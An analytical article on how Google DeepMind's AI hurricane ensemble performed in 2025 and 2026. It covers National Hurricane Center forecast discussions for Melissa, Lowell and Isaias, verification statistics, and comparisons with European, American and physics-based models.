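The DeepMind model influenced the National Hurricane Center's forecasts of Melissa from the first official track, which *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) placed between the model's track (GDMI) and the HCCA consensus. The main GFS run took the storm northeast, but most members of the GFS ensemble kept it in the Caribbean, as did most of the European and DeepMind members.

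The forecasters initially expected slow, steady strengthening, and the wind speed they first forecast for late on 25 October was more than 30 knots too low. Hogsett later said that AI models had identified the likely track and intensity very early. The first discussion supports him on the track, but it doesn't mention an AI forecast of rapid strengthening.

That forecast appears two days later, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025). Melissa later became a Category 5 hurricane, but at the time wind shear had tilted it, its centre was broad, and part of its low-level circulation lay exposed beside the thunderstorms. Forecasters expected the shear to ease over very warm water, and all 50 DeepMind members predicted a major hurricane. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, predicted that Melissa would strengthen from a tropical storm to a Category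 4 hurricane between hours 36 and 72 of the forecast. GDMI was the forecast aid closest to his numbers.

Papin noted that some regional hurricane models, which use physics, forecast an even stronger storm than DeepMind's model did. The ensemble probably helped by showing that rapid strengthening appeared in more than one run. In their preview, Cangialosi and colleagues cited Melissa as an example of how better regional models and AI ensembles together had given forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts.

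Papin had reason to be cautious about the track. GDMI had been on the northeast side of the guidance that morning but jumped to the southwest side in its next run, while the HAFS models moved the other way. He shifted the official track only slightly south, using a blend of HCCA and GDMI. The new track passed just south of Jamaica and reached the island's western end after five days.

The following morning's track crossed western Jamaica. According to Reinhart, its four-day position forecast was only 11 nautical miles off. Some of that accuracy must have been luck. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025) reported that an aircraft had just found the centre well east-southeast of its position the night before, and nobody could tell whether it had moved there or re-formed.

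By 25 October nearly all the reliable models forecast landfall in Jamaica. The GFS's forecasts had been too far east since the storm formed, and Papin discounted them. The other models' forecasts differed for the next day or so. GDMI and the European Centre's AI model predicted that Melissa would move west or slightly south of west, while the European physics-based model and HAFS predicted a drift west-northwest toward the island. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin moved the early part of the track a little south, citing the AI models' record that season. Twelve hours later the storm was moving just south of due west, as the two AI models had predicted.

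Papin was less willing to follow the model on intensity. About 40 of its 50 members now reached Category 5, but he wrote that he wasn't ready to forecast that because the track was still uncertain. He forecast a peak of 135 knots, one 5-knot step below Category 5.

The NHC took that step the same afternoon. Cangialosi and colleagues say the center first predicted Category 5 while Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, almost three days before landfall. Melissa was a tropical storm at 11 a.m. and a Category 3 hurricane by 11 p.m., so the forecast must have come with the 5 p.m. bulletin. In that bulletin's text, *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), the NHC forecaster wrote that rapid intensification was probably starting.

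At 11 p.m., in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025), another forecaster kept the 140-knot peak, citing the regional hurricane models. That forecast put the peak just before landfall and allowed for either Category 4 or Category 5 over Jamaica. The preview's claim of almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall is therefore slightly overstated, though the forecaster also wrote that the difference between the categories would hardly change the damage.

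Reinhart found that GDMI was the best model for Melissa's track, matching or slightly beating the official forecast. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than every model, including GDMI, through 96 hours. The forecasters had learned a lot from DeepMind's ensemble, but their intensity forecasts still improved on its average.

### The season's scores

On 31 October, before the season ended, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami posted what became the most widely quoted numbers, a preliminary comparison covering all 13 named storms to date. TechSpot (2025) reported the average track errors in his comparison at 120 hours as 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS. GDMI had missed Andrea and Barry, but neither storm lasted five days, so their absence could hardly affect the 120-hour average.

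The NHC's own report followed in March. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the models on identical sets of Atlantic forecasts, leaving out the first two storms. These are the average track errors, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Forecasts | GDMI | Official NHC | HCCA | European model | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 26.8 |
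| 24 | 170 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| 48 | 135 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 |
| 72 | 103 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
| 96 | 78 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 |
| 120 | 59 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 |

McNoldy's figures held up well. According to the NHC paper, GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, but that understates the paper's own results. From 24 to 72 hours, GDMI's errors were 15% to 18% smaller. The wording probably comes from the skill chart, which compares both forecasts with the crude CLIPER5 baseline. At 72 hours the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles, so GDMI's skill was 77% and the official forecast's was 72%. The five-point gap looks small on such a chart, even though GDMI's error was nearly a fifth smaller than the official forecast's.

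The results also seem to conflict with Hogsett's statement to the National Weather Service that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. GDMI had a lower average track error than the official forecast at seven of the eight forecast times in the Atlantic. His claim may well hold over several years, and GDMI had results from only one season.

In the eastern Pacific the pattern was reversed. GDMI and the official forecast were about equally accurate through 36 hours, and GDMI was more accurate at longer ranges. At 96 hours its average error was 56.7 nautical miles, against 77.8 for the official forecast, over 66 forecasts. At 120 hours it was 87.3 against 111.9, over 49 forecasts. GDMI achieved this in a season when the NHC's own Pacific forecasts were the most accurate on record at most ranges.

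Together, the results from the two oceans don't clearly show that the model is especially good at short range or at long range. The samples are smaller than they look, because successive forecasts of one storm often share the same error. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts came from 11 storms at most, so a difference of 5 nautical miles at that range, in either direction, means very little.

No hurricane struck the United States in 2025, for the first time in ten years, and few storms crossed the Gulf. The model entered 2026 with a strong record in live forecasting, but almost none of that record came from the Gulf, the region that mattered for Isaias.

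GDMI and the official forecast were closer in accuracy on **intensity**. The Atlantic comparison covered 195 forecasts at 12 hours, falling to 59 at 120. GDMI beat the official forecast by less than one knot at 36, 48 and 60 hours, and tied it at 72. The official forecast was better by a knot at 12 hours and by 1.5 knots at 120, and the two were almost equal at 24 and 96. Local 10 overstated the result when it described DeepMind's model as the best for most periods, since GDMI beat the official forecast at only three of the eight and tied it at one. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every range.

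These results are still impressive for a model with a 28-km grid. In 48-hour Atlantic forecasts, GDMI's average intensity error was 12.3 knots, compared with 15.5 for HAFS-A and 24.3 for the European model. The year was also difficult to forecast, with official intensity errors 16% to 50% above their five-year averages because so many storms strengthened rapidly.

Rapid intensification remained a weak point. Cangialosi and colleagues scored the models on how often they correctly predicted it, counting both misses and false alarms. GDMI did about as well as the older HWRF, and the official forecasts beat both. This may be partly because GDMI is an ensemble mean. During Melissa, Papin looked at how many individual members reached Category 5, which the mean doesn't show.

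### Why beating the GFS isn't the same as beating the NHC

Across the same 59 forecasts, DeepMind's five-day track error was 189 nautical miles smaller than the GFS's, about one nautical mile smaller than the European model's, and 11 nautical miles larger than HCCA's.

The GFS was unusually easy to beat in the Atlantic that year. McNoldy found that its five-day errors were the highest in 20 years, as reported in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The GFS forecast was also a single run, whereas GDMI averages 50. The mean of the GFS's own ensemble had a five-day error of 192 nautical miles, so averaging alone would have removed most of the gap. The difference between 165 and 360 nautical miles therefore combines a better model, the benefit of averaging and a bad year for the GFS, and shouldn't be read as the advantage of AI over physics.

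The case for DeepMind's model is much stronger at three days. Its error of 66.5 nautical miles was about a third smaller than those of the European model and the GFS ensemble mean, neither of which performed disastrously that season. Three days is also closer to the lead time at which the NHC decides which stretch of coast needs a watch.

Beating the official forecast, even narrowly, is a harder test because forecasters see all the models, know their recent records, and by August were using DeepMind's. If GDMI helped to improve the official track, it also made that track harder to beat. GDMI's lead therefore suggests that forecasters could have gained from giving it even more weight in forecasts one to three days ahead.

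They couldn't have known that in August. More than a dozen aids are in use, and one of them will finish first every season, partly by luck. A forecaster who had followed the previous year's winner might have done badly. GDMI's sudden shift on 23 October also shows that following a single model could have put people in Jamaica at risk.

Another season would help to separate skill from luck. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model again ranked first for track forecasts in Franklin's scores through early September 2026.

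## June to September 2026: the model's record before Isaias

James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who had scored the forecasts of Erin, also scored the 2026 season's forecasts through 6 September, pooling storms from the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. In his results, which Local 10 published on 10 September, GDMI had lower average track errors than every other aid he compared. It also beat the official NHC track, by as much as 30% at five days. Its advantage over both the NHC and HCCA was most striking at four and five days.

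A second year in first place is better evidence of skill than the size of the lead. If a dozen forecasting aids were equally good, the previous year's winner would finish first again by chance only about one year in twelve.

GDMI's intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, though they compared well with those of the HAFS hurricane models. HCCA had the lowest intensity errors. Going into October, forecasters therefore had good reason to look first at GDMI for a storm's track and at HCCA for its intensity.

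Franklin's comparison left out the European Centre's physics-based model and its AI model. These are serious omissions, because in 2025 the physics-based model nearly matched GDMI in five-day Atlantic track forecasts, and Lowry rated the AI model's tracks as similar to DeepMind's. Franklin's figures support ranking GDMI first only among the models he included, although Local 10 described it as the most accurate of all publicly available guidance.

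### Few Atlantic storms to test it on

Most of the storms in the sample were in the Pacific. Franklin (2025) had explained on Bluesky that he combined ocean basins to get a more robust sample. That makes sense when both basins are active, but in 2026 the Atlantic had few storms. In mid-August Jacksonville Today (2026) counted nine named storms in the eastern and central Pacific and three in the Atlantic. By 4 September the Atlantic had had five, all short-lived, according to Insurance Journal's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Remains Most Tranquil Since 1941* (2026).

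Short-lived storms add little or nothing to an average for five-day forecasts, so GDMI's 30% lead must have come mainly from the Pacific. In the Atlantic, the official five-day track forecast had been slightly better than GDMI's in 2025, and Franklin's pooled figures couldn't show whether that had changed.

Forecasters had expected a quiet Atlantic because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. El Niño strengthens the high-level westerly winds over the Caribbean and the tropical Atlantic, where the winds near the surface blow from the east. This increases wind shear, which tilts young storms and pulls them apart. In June, Colorado State University (2026) predicted shear well above normal across both regions. Phil Klotzbach, the university's lead seasonal forecaster, said in the Insurance Journal report, "We're crushing all sorts of shear records this year."

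The season was even quieter than the forecasts had suggested. On 10 September, normally the peak, there was no named storm anywhere in the Atlantic, and the NHC saw no chance of a hurricane in the next seven days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the wait for a first hurricane was about to become the longest since satellite records began in the 1960s, passing the record of 11 September set in 2002 and 2013. Isaias became a hurricane late on 7 October, which tied a historical record for lateness, according to CBS News' *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026). It was the season's only hurricane, and NewsRadio WIOD's *2026 Hurricane Season Among Quietest On Record* (2026) reported that the Atlantic hadn't had so few in a season since 1925.

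GDMI had no Atlantic hurricanes to forecast in 2026 before Isaias, so its record with them came entirely from 2025. Its best recent test was a storm near Hawaii.

### Hurricane Lowell

Lowell reached Category 5 on 2 September and was still a Category 4 hurricane three days later as it began to turn toward Hawaii, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Category 4 Hurricane Lowell turning toward Hawaii* (2026). A weak ridge of high pressure to its north had been steering it west. Forecasters expected a low northeast of the islands to move southwest and erode the ridge, which would let Lowell turn sharply north.

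The danger to Hawaii depended on when Lowell turned north. Early on 5 September it was moving west at 6 knots, so a turn 12 hours later than expected would have put its northward path about 72 nautical miles farther west. The National Hurricane Center reported then that most models forecast the centre to pass 100 to 200 nautical miles west of Kauai County, the westernmost inhabited part of Hawaii. The forecaster singled out HCCA and GDMI as having performed well for this storm.

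Over the next two days the forecasts moved east, toward the islands. On 6 September, with HCCA and GDMI on the eastern edge of the guidance, the National Hurricane Center shifted its forecast track to pass about 100 nautical miles west of Kauai County. The models moved east again, and the center made another small shift. Its forecast now brought 50-knot winds across Niihau in about 36 hours. The guidance moved further east that afternoon, and the center adjusted its track again. By the next day, it was reporting another small eastward shift in the models. Lowell sideswiped Kauai and Niihau.

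Franklin found that GDMI had substantially lower track errors for Lowell than any competitor, including the official forecast. But he also plotted each successive forecast of where Lowell would be at its closest approach to Hawaii, starting five days ahead. GDMI's positions jumped around before trending east, while those in the NHC's official forecasts moved east gradually. Franklin judged that the official forecast converged on the right track faster and had more consistent timing.

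A forecast can have the lowest average error and still take longer to settle. These invented figures show how far five successive forecasts put a storm from its true position at one fixed time:

| Forecast | Jumpy model | Steady forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 40 miles west | 70 miles west |
| 2 | 20 miles east | 50 miles west |
| 3 | 50 miles west | 30 miles west |
| 4 | 30 miles east | 20 miles west |
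| 5 (latest) | 10 miles west | 10 miles west |
| Average error | 30 miles | 36 miles |
| Average change between forecasts | 62.5 miles | 15 miles |

The model's forecasts shift more than the steady forecast, but their average error is lower. The steady forecast gets within 30 miles on the third attempt and stays within that distance, whereas the model is 50 miles off at that point and then misses on the other side.

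The mean of the 50 forecasts can jump because all 50 start from the same analysis. If a new analysis puts the low near Hawaii in a slightly different place, every forecast can turn the storm earlier or later, which shifts the mean. This probably happened with Lowell, though neither Franklin nor the NHC identified the cause.

### Why forecasters give up some accuracy

When a model's forecast shifts, a forecaster can't tell at first whether the change reflects a real trend or will reverse six hours later. If the forecaster follows a shift that reverses, a county might order an evacuation, cancel it and then order it again, and fewer people may listen the second time. Waiting to confirm a real trend leaves the forecast wrong for longer and gives people in the storm's new path less time to prepare.

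Forecasters can compromise by moving the official track part of the way toward the latest guidance. Suppose a forecaster always moves it halfway, and the guidance suddenly shifts 60 miles east. If the guidance returns to its old position in the next run, the official track moves only 30 miles east and then back to 15. If the shift is real and the guidance stays there, the official track is 30 miles east after one forecast, 45 after two and 52.5 after three, still 7.5 miles short. Real forecasters use judgment rather than a fixed fraction, and can move faster when they understand why the models have changed.

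According to Local 10, the NHC knows that it gives up some accuracy for consistency, and aims to be the best source on both. It had largely managed that against the older models. Cangialosi and colleagues found that its four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts for 2023–25 were both steadier and more accurate than those models' forecasts. GDMI made the trade-off harder, because a forecaster who moved only partway toward its track might now be stopping short of the more accurate forecast.

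The National Hurricane Center's small shifts to Lowell's forecast track all went in the same direction, which suggests in hindsight that each was too small. But on 6 September the center explicitly allowed for further eastward shifts when it described an increasing chance of hurricane-force gusts on Kauai and Niihau. This warned people there of the risk before the official track had moved all the way.

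A month before Isaias, the same discussion described HCCA and GDMI as "typically better-performing". Norcross recalled in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of 2025 forecasters hadn't known how much weight to give DeepMind's model, but noted that it now had a track record. The NHC was still cautious about favouring any single model, warning in its 2026 training slides, *What the Models Are Telling Us*, that the best one often changes from season to season.

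### The European and American AI models

Other AI systems were available besides DeepMind's ensemble. The European Centre launched an AI ensemble in July 2025, and the US government launched one in December, according to Lowry. The 2026 hurricane season was the American ensemble's first.

The European AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), produces both a single forecast and an ensemble. ECMWF reported in *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* that AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the centre's physics-based model for most weather variables, and was substantially better at predicting cyclone tracks.

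In October 2025 Franklin pointed out that an aid coded EAII, apparently the European AI model, came from a 12-hour-old run half the time, while GDMI almost always came from a 6-hour-old one. Direct comparisons were therefore somewhat unfair to EAII, and some of the difference between the two may reflect how quickly the forecasts reached the NHC.

The model's great weakness was forecasting intensity. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) found that its wind forecasts for 2025 storms averaged almost 29 knots too low worldwide. With an error of that size, the model would forecast a 110-knot Category 3 hurricane as an 81-knot Category 1. The paper attributed the error to the model's coarse grid and a training method that smooths out extremes.

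The researchers trained a second system, AIFS-TC, to predict the AI model's intensity errors, without changing the model itself. One part uses decision trees, which work from summary figures such as the storm's predicted track and strength. The other is a neural network that uses maps of wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. Together they estimate the forecast's error, and the system adjusts the wind and central pressure to correct it. The team trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024, giving extra weight to rapid intensification, and tested it on storms from 2025.

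The correction reduced the average bias from almost −29 knots to about −2. The average size of the error, a stricter measure because overestimates and underestimates do not cancel, fell to about 11 knots. This was roughly a third of what it had been and statistically indistinguishable from the error of DeepMind's model. It implies an uncorrected error of around 33 knots, nearly all of it from underestimates, which helps to explain why a fairly simple correction worked so well. In cases of rapid intensification, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23, still more than the range of wind speeds that Category 3 covers.

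When the Centre announced this work on 3 August, it was not yet using the correction in real time. The first version also corrected only the single forecast, although the team showed a prototype for the ensemble with Hurricane Fausto in July. Forecasters using the European AI ensemble in 2026 still had to assume that its winds were too low. In its training slides, the NHC rates both the European AI model and DeepMind's as good for track and intensity, but the 2025 evidence supports that rating only for DeepMind's model. The NHC also cautions that neither is good for analysing a storm's environment.

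The American AI system includes a single forecast, AIGFS, and a 31-member ensemble, AIGEFS. Carrier Management (2026) reported that a 16-day AIGFS forecast took about 40 minutes and used 0.3% of the computing resources of the conventional GFS. According to NOAA, AIGFS greatly reduced cyclone track errors at longer ranges, and early results suggested that AIGEFS extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with its physics-based counterpart. NOAA obtained these results before the season, and forecasters had little chance to check them because the Atlantic had no hurricanes.

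### A September hurricane that never came

In mid-September the AI and physics-based models gave different forecasts for a broad area of low pressure in the open Atlantic. Lowry (2026), in *New Area to Watch Over the Middle Atlantic this Week*, reported on 14 September that DeepMind's ensemble gave it a better than 70% chance of developing that week. In most of the members where it developed, it became a strong hurricane. The European AI ensemble showed a similarly high chance that a storm would form, but only a handful of the roughly 50 members of the physics-based European ensemble produced one. The NHC put the chance at 30%. Lowry thought the answer was probably somewhere in between, and leaned toward development.

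No Atlantic hurricane formed until Isaias, more than three weeks later. The disturbance may have become one of the weaker storms that formed in between, but the strong hurricane in so many of DeepMind's forecasts never formed. This isn't strong evidence against the model. If more than half of the developing members showed a strong hurricane, the ensemble's probability of one was 35% or more, which still left a substantial chance that none would form. Testing such probabilities would take many similar cases.

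The episode exposes a gap in the model's record. The NHC scores track and intensity forecasts only for storms that already exist when the forecast begins. GDMI could therefore lead Franklin's rankings even if DeepMind's ensemble often predicted hurricanes that never formed.

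## Early October 2026: the models disagree about where the storm will go

Three weeks after DeepMind's ensemble had forecast an Atlantic hurricane that never formed, AI models were again predicting a stronger storm than the physics-based models, this time in the Gulf. On Monday 5 October, Truchelut (2026) wrote in *The System is Down* that late the previous week the AI models had backed off predicting a storm, but had then shifted over a couple of days toward a more powerful one. The physics-based models were also starting to produce a storm, but the AI models gave it a much higher peak on Friday 9 October and brought it to the Gulf Coast sooner.

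The storm was then only a broad area of low pressure in the southwestern Gulf. The NHC had labelled it Invest 92L, using its term for a disturbance it is studying closely. Thunderstorms were forming farther south than most models had predicted, and surface winds suggested that a weak centre was taking shape somewhere north of Veracruz, Mexico. The location mattered because wind shear was strong over the northern Gulf and much weaker in the far south. Truchelut expected that the longer the disturbance stayed south, the stronger it could become. The odds of development rose from 70% that morning to 80% by late afternoon, according to The Eyewall's *It only takes one* (2026).

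The disturbance became a tropical depression on Tuesday afternoon. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) put its centre about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi, moving east at 5 mph. The Texas coast was due north of it. Which state the storm hit would depend on how far east it travelled before turning north.

### Which models pointed where

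According to Lowry, the physics-based models (he names the European and GFS ensembles) favoured a weaker, slower storm landing closer to Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models (he names DeepMind's models and the European and American AI ensembles) favoured a stronger, faster one landing closer to coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

The difference in speed was large. Isaias took about 76 hours to travel from the depression's first reported position to Destin, roughly 800 miles away in a straight line, averaging between 10 and 11 mph. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. A storm that left the same place and reached the mouth of the Mississippi a day after Isaias reached Destin would have averaged only about 6 mph.

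Meszaros gives the western target as southeastern Louisiana and doesn't name the models. This may well be the forecast Lowry describes. A storm heading due north for Gulfport, Mississippi, would first cross the Mississippi delta in Louisiana, which sticks out into the Gulf directly south of the Mississippi coast. Each ensemble also had dozens of members, and their simulated storms could have landed in both states. Lowry describes the European and GFS ensembles together as the western group, so his description doesn't assign Louisiana to one and Mississippi to the other.

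The split also wasn't purely between AI and physics-based models. EconoTimes, summarizing the NHC's late-morning forecast on 7 October, says that AI models predicted a track farther east than "many" conventional models did. The HCCA consensus and GDMI both had eastern tracks. If GDMI was not one of HCCA's inputs, then either some of those inputs also had eastern tracks or HCCA's bias corrections moved the blend east.

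The most detailed account of a DeepMind run before the storm had a name comes from Lanza (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast*, published on the evening of 6 October. The forecasts that can be tied to a date are mostly ranges and comparisons:

| Forecast | Model | Place of landfall | Timing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October, 0600 UTC | DeepMind ensemble | Not reported | Faster than the European ensemble | Stronger than the European ensemble |
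| 5 October, 0600 UTC | European physics-based ensemble | Not reported | Slower | Weaker |
| 6 October, 1200 UTC | DeepMind's regular ensemble | Central Gulf Coast | Friday night or Saturday | About a 90% chance of a hurricane and 45% of a major one |
| 6 October | DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble | Not reported | Not reported | 55% of members peak as a major hurricane, 22% land as one |
| 7 October, late morning | GDMI | East of the official track | On the faster side of the guidance | On the stronger side of the guidance |

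The two DeepMind ensembles gave 45% and 55% odds of a major hurricane. The difference may be due to chance, which commonly shifts such a percentage by about seven points in an ensemble of only 50 members. In the larger ensemble, 60% of the members that became major hurricanes weakened below that strength before landfall. DeepMind's model therefore forecast a stronger storm than the physics-based models did, but also forecast that shear near the coast would weaken it.

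Lanza was more cautious about predicting that weakening. He said that late in the season, shear from the southwest can help carry air away from the top of a hurricane and keep the storm fairly strong. He also said the likely track crossed some of the most heat-rich water in the Gulf, although the storm wouldn't stay over it for long.

### Whether DeepMind pointed to the Panhandle from the start

According to Meszaros, DeepMind's model "called it right out of the gate" and predicted landfall in the western Panhandle. The dated evidence supports this claim only from about the time the depression formed.

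Some AI models began to forecast less development in the first days of October. If DeepMind's was one of them, its earliest runs can't have consistently forecast a hurricane in the Panhandle. On 5 October Truchelut used a map to compare where DeepMind's ensemble and the European one put the storm early on Saturday. He said they differed on its speed and strength, and told everyone from Louisiana to the Panhandle to watch the system carefully.

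The run from 1200 UTC on 6 October is harder to interpret. Lanza wrote that it showed a track toward the "central Gulf Coast", which doesn't exclude Florida. The NHC used almost the same phrase for the coast from southeastern Louisiana to the Panhandle in its first advisory on the depression, issued that afternoon. Lanza put the area of greatest concern between Biloxi, Mississippi, and Destin, a stretch of about 140 miles with the western Panhandle at its eastern end.

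The evidence is better for the following morning. Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a page that repackages NHC data, shows that the official forecast issued early on 7 October put the storm near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday. Six hours later the NHC moved its track east, and GDMI's track was still farther east. Alabama has only about 30 miles of Gulf coast east of Mobile Bay, so GDMI's track probably led either there or to Florida.

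Lowry's account fits this timing. He reports that when the storm was three days away, DeepMind's models predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and were closer to Destin than the other systems. Three days before landfall was the evening of 6 October, just after the depression formed. Meszaros's description is therefore reasonable if the "gate" was the formation of the depression and the western Panhandle includes a little of Alabama. The dated evidence from earlier runs shows a faster and stronger storm but not a landfall in the Panhandle.

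The public forecast had to cover both possibilities. *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* (Klos, 2026) reported on 6 October that the NHC's first landfall zone ran about 250 miles, from New Orleans to Panama City Beach. The next morning's hurricane watch was about as long, from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida (Action News Jax, *Talking the Tropics w/Mike*, 2026).

### The winds steering the storm

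A hurricane moves mostly with the wind around it. On Monday 5 October that wind was weak. Truchelut expected the disturbance to move slowly until late in the week, when a strengthening ridge of high pressure east of Florida and a trough of low pressure extending into the southern Plains would begin to steer it north.

A ridge is an elongated area of high pressure. In the Northern Hemisphere, air circulates clockwise around high pressure, so the winds on a ridge's western side blow from the south. A trough is an elongated area of low pressure. Air circulates counterclockwise around it, so the winds on its eastern side blow from the south or southwest. A storm with a ridge to its east and a trough to its west is in a channel of air moving north.

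The National Hurricane Center's Discussion 7, from the early morning of 8 October, gives the clearest official account of how this channel would form. Isaias was then moving east-northeast at 8 knots. Philippe Papin, who had also written several of the Melissa forecasts, called the ridge the most critical steering feature. It was centred east of the Bahamas and building westward, which strengthened the southerly winds over the eastern Gulf. A trough a few miles up stretched across the northern Gulf coast. Another disturbance, arriving from the Rocky Mountains, would reinforce that trough and produce a sharper southward bend in the winds over east Texas. Papin expected the ridge and the strengthened trough to turn Isaias northeast and then north over the next 24 to 48 hours.

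He also described what would happen after landfall. The trough would capture the storm from the west and bend its path slightly back that way, while Isaias lost its tropical character and helped to form a strong, slow-moving low over the Tennessee Valley. (Forecasters call it a cutoff low because it has separated from the main band of westerly winds.)

The same features could produce a landfall in either place, depending on their exact position and timing. If the ridge extended west sooner, it would limit how far east the storm could go before turning north. A sharper dip over Texas would also favour a western landfall, because the winds ahead of it would blow more directly from the south, or even from the southeast. If the trough moved east more quickly, it would push the storm ahead of it toward Florida. Papin didn't attribute the models' disagreement to any of these differences, so it's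 unclear which, if any, was responsible.

### How speed and depth can change the landfall

Forward speed mattered because Isaias had to go east before it went north. Suppose two forecasts have the storm moving east-northeast for 48 hours, one at 8 knots and the other at 6, and the large-scale winds then turn both north at the same time. The slower forecast storm will be about 83 nautical miles farther west when it turns. If both then move due north, most of that gap will remain when they reach the coast.

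A late storm would also meet different winds. In Papin's forecast, Isaias moved about 50 miles west in the 12 hours after it went inland, as the trough captured it. A storm running a day late would still have been over the Gulf then, and the same winds could have pushed it west before landfall, perhaps as far as Mississippi. Papin didn't make this argument, but it follows from the pattern he described.

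Depth matters because the wind changes with height. A strong hurricane's circulation extends through most of the layer where weather occurs, so the storm moves roughly with the average wind over that depth. A weak storm usually has a shallower circulation and follows the winds in the lowest few miles. On 8 October the shear over Isaias was westerly at around 20 knots, meaning the high-level winds blew more strongly from the west than the low-level winds did. A deep storm would therefore get a stronger push to the east than a shallow one.

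This extra push can matter even if it is small. An extra 2.5 knots of eastward motion over 48 hours moves a storm 120 nautical miles farther east, nearly the distance from Biloxi to Destin.

On the morning of 8 October, radar on a research aircraft showed that the storm's circulation still tilted with height, though less than during the previous day's flight. Continued wind shear might have kept the storm tilted and shallow, but it straightened and strengthened, then took the faster, more easterly path that the AI models had predicted.

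The Earth's rotation affects wind more strongly at higher latitudes, which makes a Northern Hemisphere hurricane drift slowly northwest relative to the air around it. Storms with broad wind fields drift faster. In a stronger Isaias with a larger wind field, this drift would therefore have offset some of the eastward push from the high-level winds.

It's also difficult to tell which difference between the forecasts came first. A storm that became strong early would have been deeper, so high-level winds could have carried it faster and farther east. But a storm that moved faster for some other reason would have spent less time in the rising shear near the coast and so stayed stronger. Its track could also have taken it over warmer water. Either sequence would produce the strong, fast storm and eastern landfall in the AI forecasts.

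### What could explain the split

Papin wrote in Discussion 7 that the physics-based models were farther west and the AI models farther east, but he gave no reason. According to EconoTimes, the NHC had noted the day before that the eastern forecasts also showed a stronger, faster storm, but this doesn't establish that strength or speed caused the split. Klos attributed the ensembles' disagreement to wind shear and dry air in the storm's path. These would make any forecast of the storm less certain, but they don't explain why the AI models were on one side and many of the physics-based models on the other.

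Different starting pictures alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The European AI and physics-based ensembles start from the European Centre's analyses, and the two American ensembles start from American ones. If Lowry's grouping is right, the AI ensemble in each pair leaned east and the physics-based one leaned west. Two pairs are a small sample, though, and the ensembles in each pair don't start from identical states.

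A simple eastward bias is not a good explanation either. During Melissa in 2025, the GFS predicted a track too far east, while DeepMind's model and the European AI model correctly predicted a more westerly one.

The storm's depth is a more promising explanation, although it applies differently to the two kinds of model. A physics-based model calculates how the surrounding wind moves the storm on its grid. If that storm is too weak and shallow, the model may move it too slowly and too far west. In DeepMind's model, the predicted maximum wind is a separate output that doesn't affect the next step, so a forecast of a major hurricane couldn't by itself shift the track toward Florida. Depth could affect the track only through the model's wind and pressure maps, where storms are usually too weak as well.

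But an AI model might move a weak-looking storm correctly because of its training data. The weak-looking storms in ERA5 still roughly follow the paths of the real hurricanes, because observations keep correcting their positions. A network trained on ERA5 could learn that a shallow-looking storm in a certain weather pattern moves like a deep one. The European AI model's winds for 2025 storms were almost 29 knots too low on average, yet Lowry puts it in the eastern group for Isaias. This is consistent with the AI models having learned how real hurricanes move, but it doesn't prove it.

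Researchers could test these explanations by sorting the members of the European physics-based ensemble by the storm's strength on 7 October and checking whether the stronger storms made landfall farther east. If they did, the storm's depth probably contributed to the split. Researchers could also start a physics-based model with a deeper storm and leave the surrounding weather unchanged. If the track hardly moved, the cause was more likely the ridge or the trough, and comparing the two groups' maps would show where they began to differ.

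Nobody appears to have published such a test for Isaias. Lowry told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why an AI model might get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, the University of Miami researcher who scored forecasts from the 2025 season, told her that this makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable, because they like to know why an answer is right.

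## 6 to 9 October: how the National Hurricane Center used the model

Nobody could explain why the models disagreed about Isaias, but the NHC had to publish a single track every six hours. Between 6 and 8 October it moved that track east, toward GDMI and HCCA. Its hurricane watch and later warning both covered Destin, but its forecast track still reached the coast too far west.

The bulletins below give the outline. Times are Central, the local time in Destin, where Isaias came ashore at 8:30 p.m. on 9 October.

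| Bulletin | Hours before landfall | Official track | GDMI and HCCA | Hurricane watch or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory 1, 6 October, 4 p.m. | 76.5 | Toward the northern Gulf Coast on Friday | Not reported | None |
| Advisory 3, 7 October, 4 a.m. | 64.5 | Near Mobile, Alabama, by Saturday | Not reported | None, but watches likely later that day |
| Advisory 4, 7 October, 10 a.m. | 58.5 | Farther east than before | Both east of the official track | Watch from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida |
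| Advisory 5, 7 October, 4 p.m. | 52.5 | Landfall late Friday or early Saturday | Not reported | Not reported |
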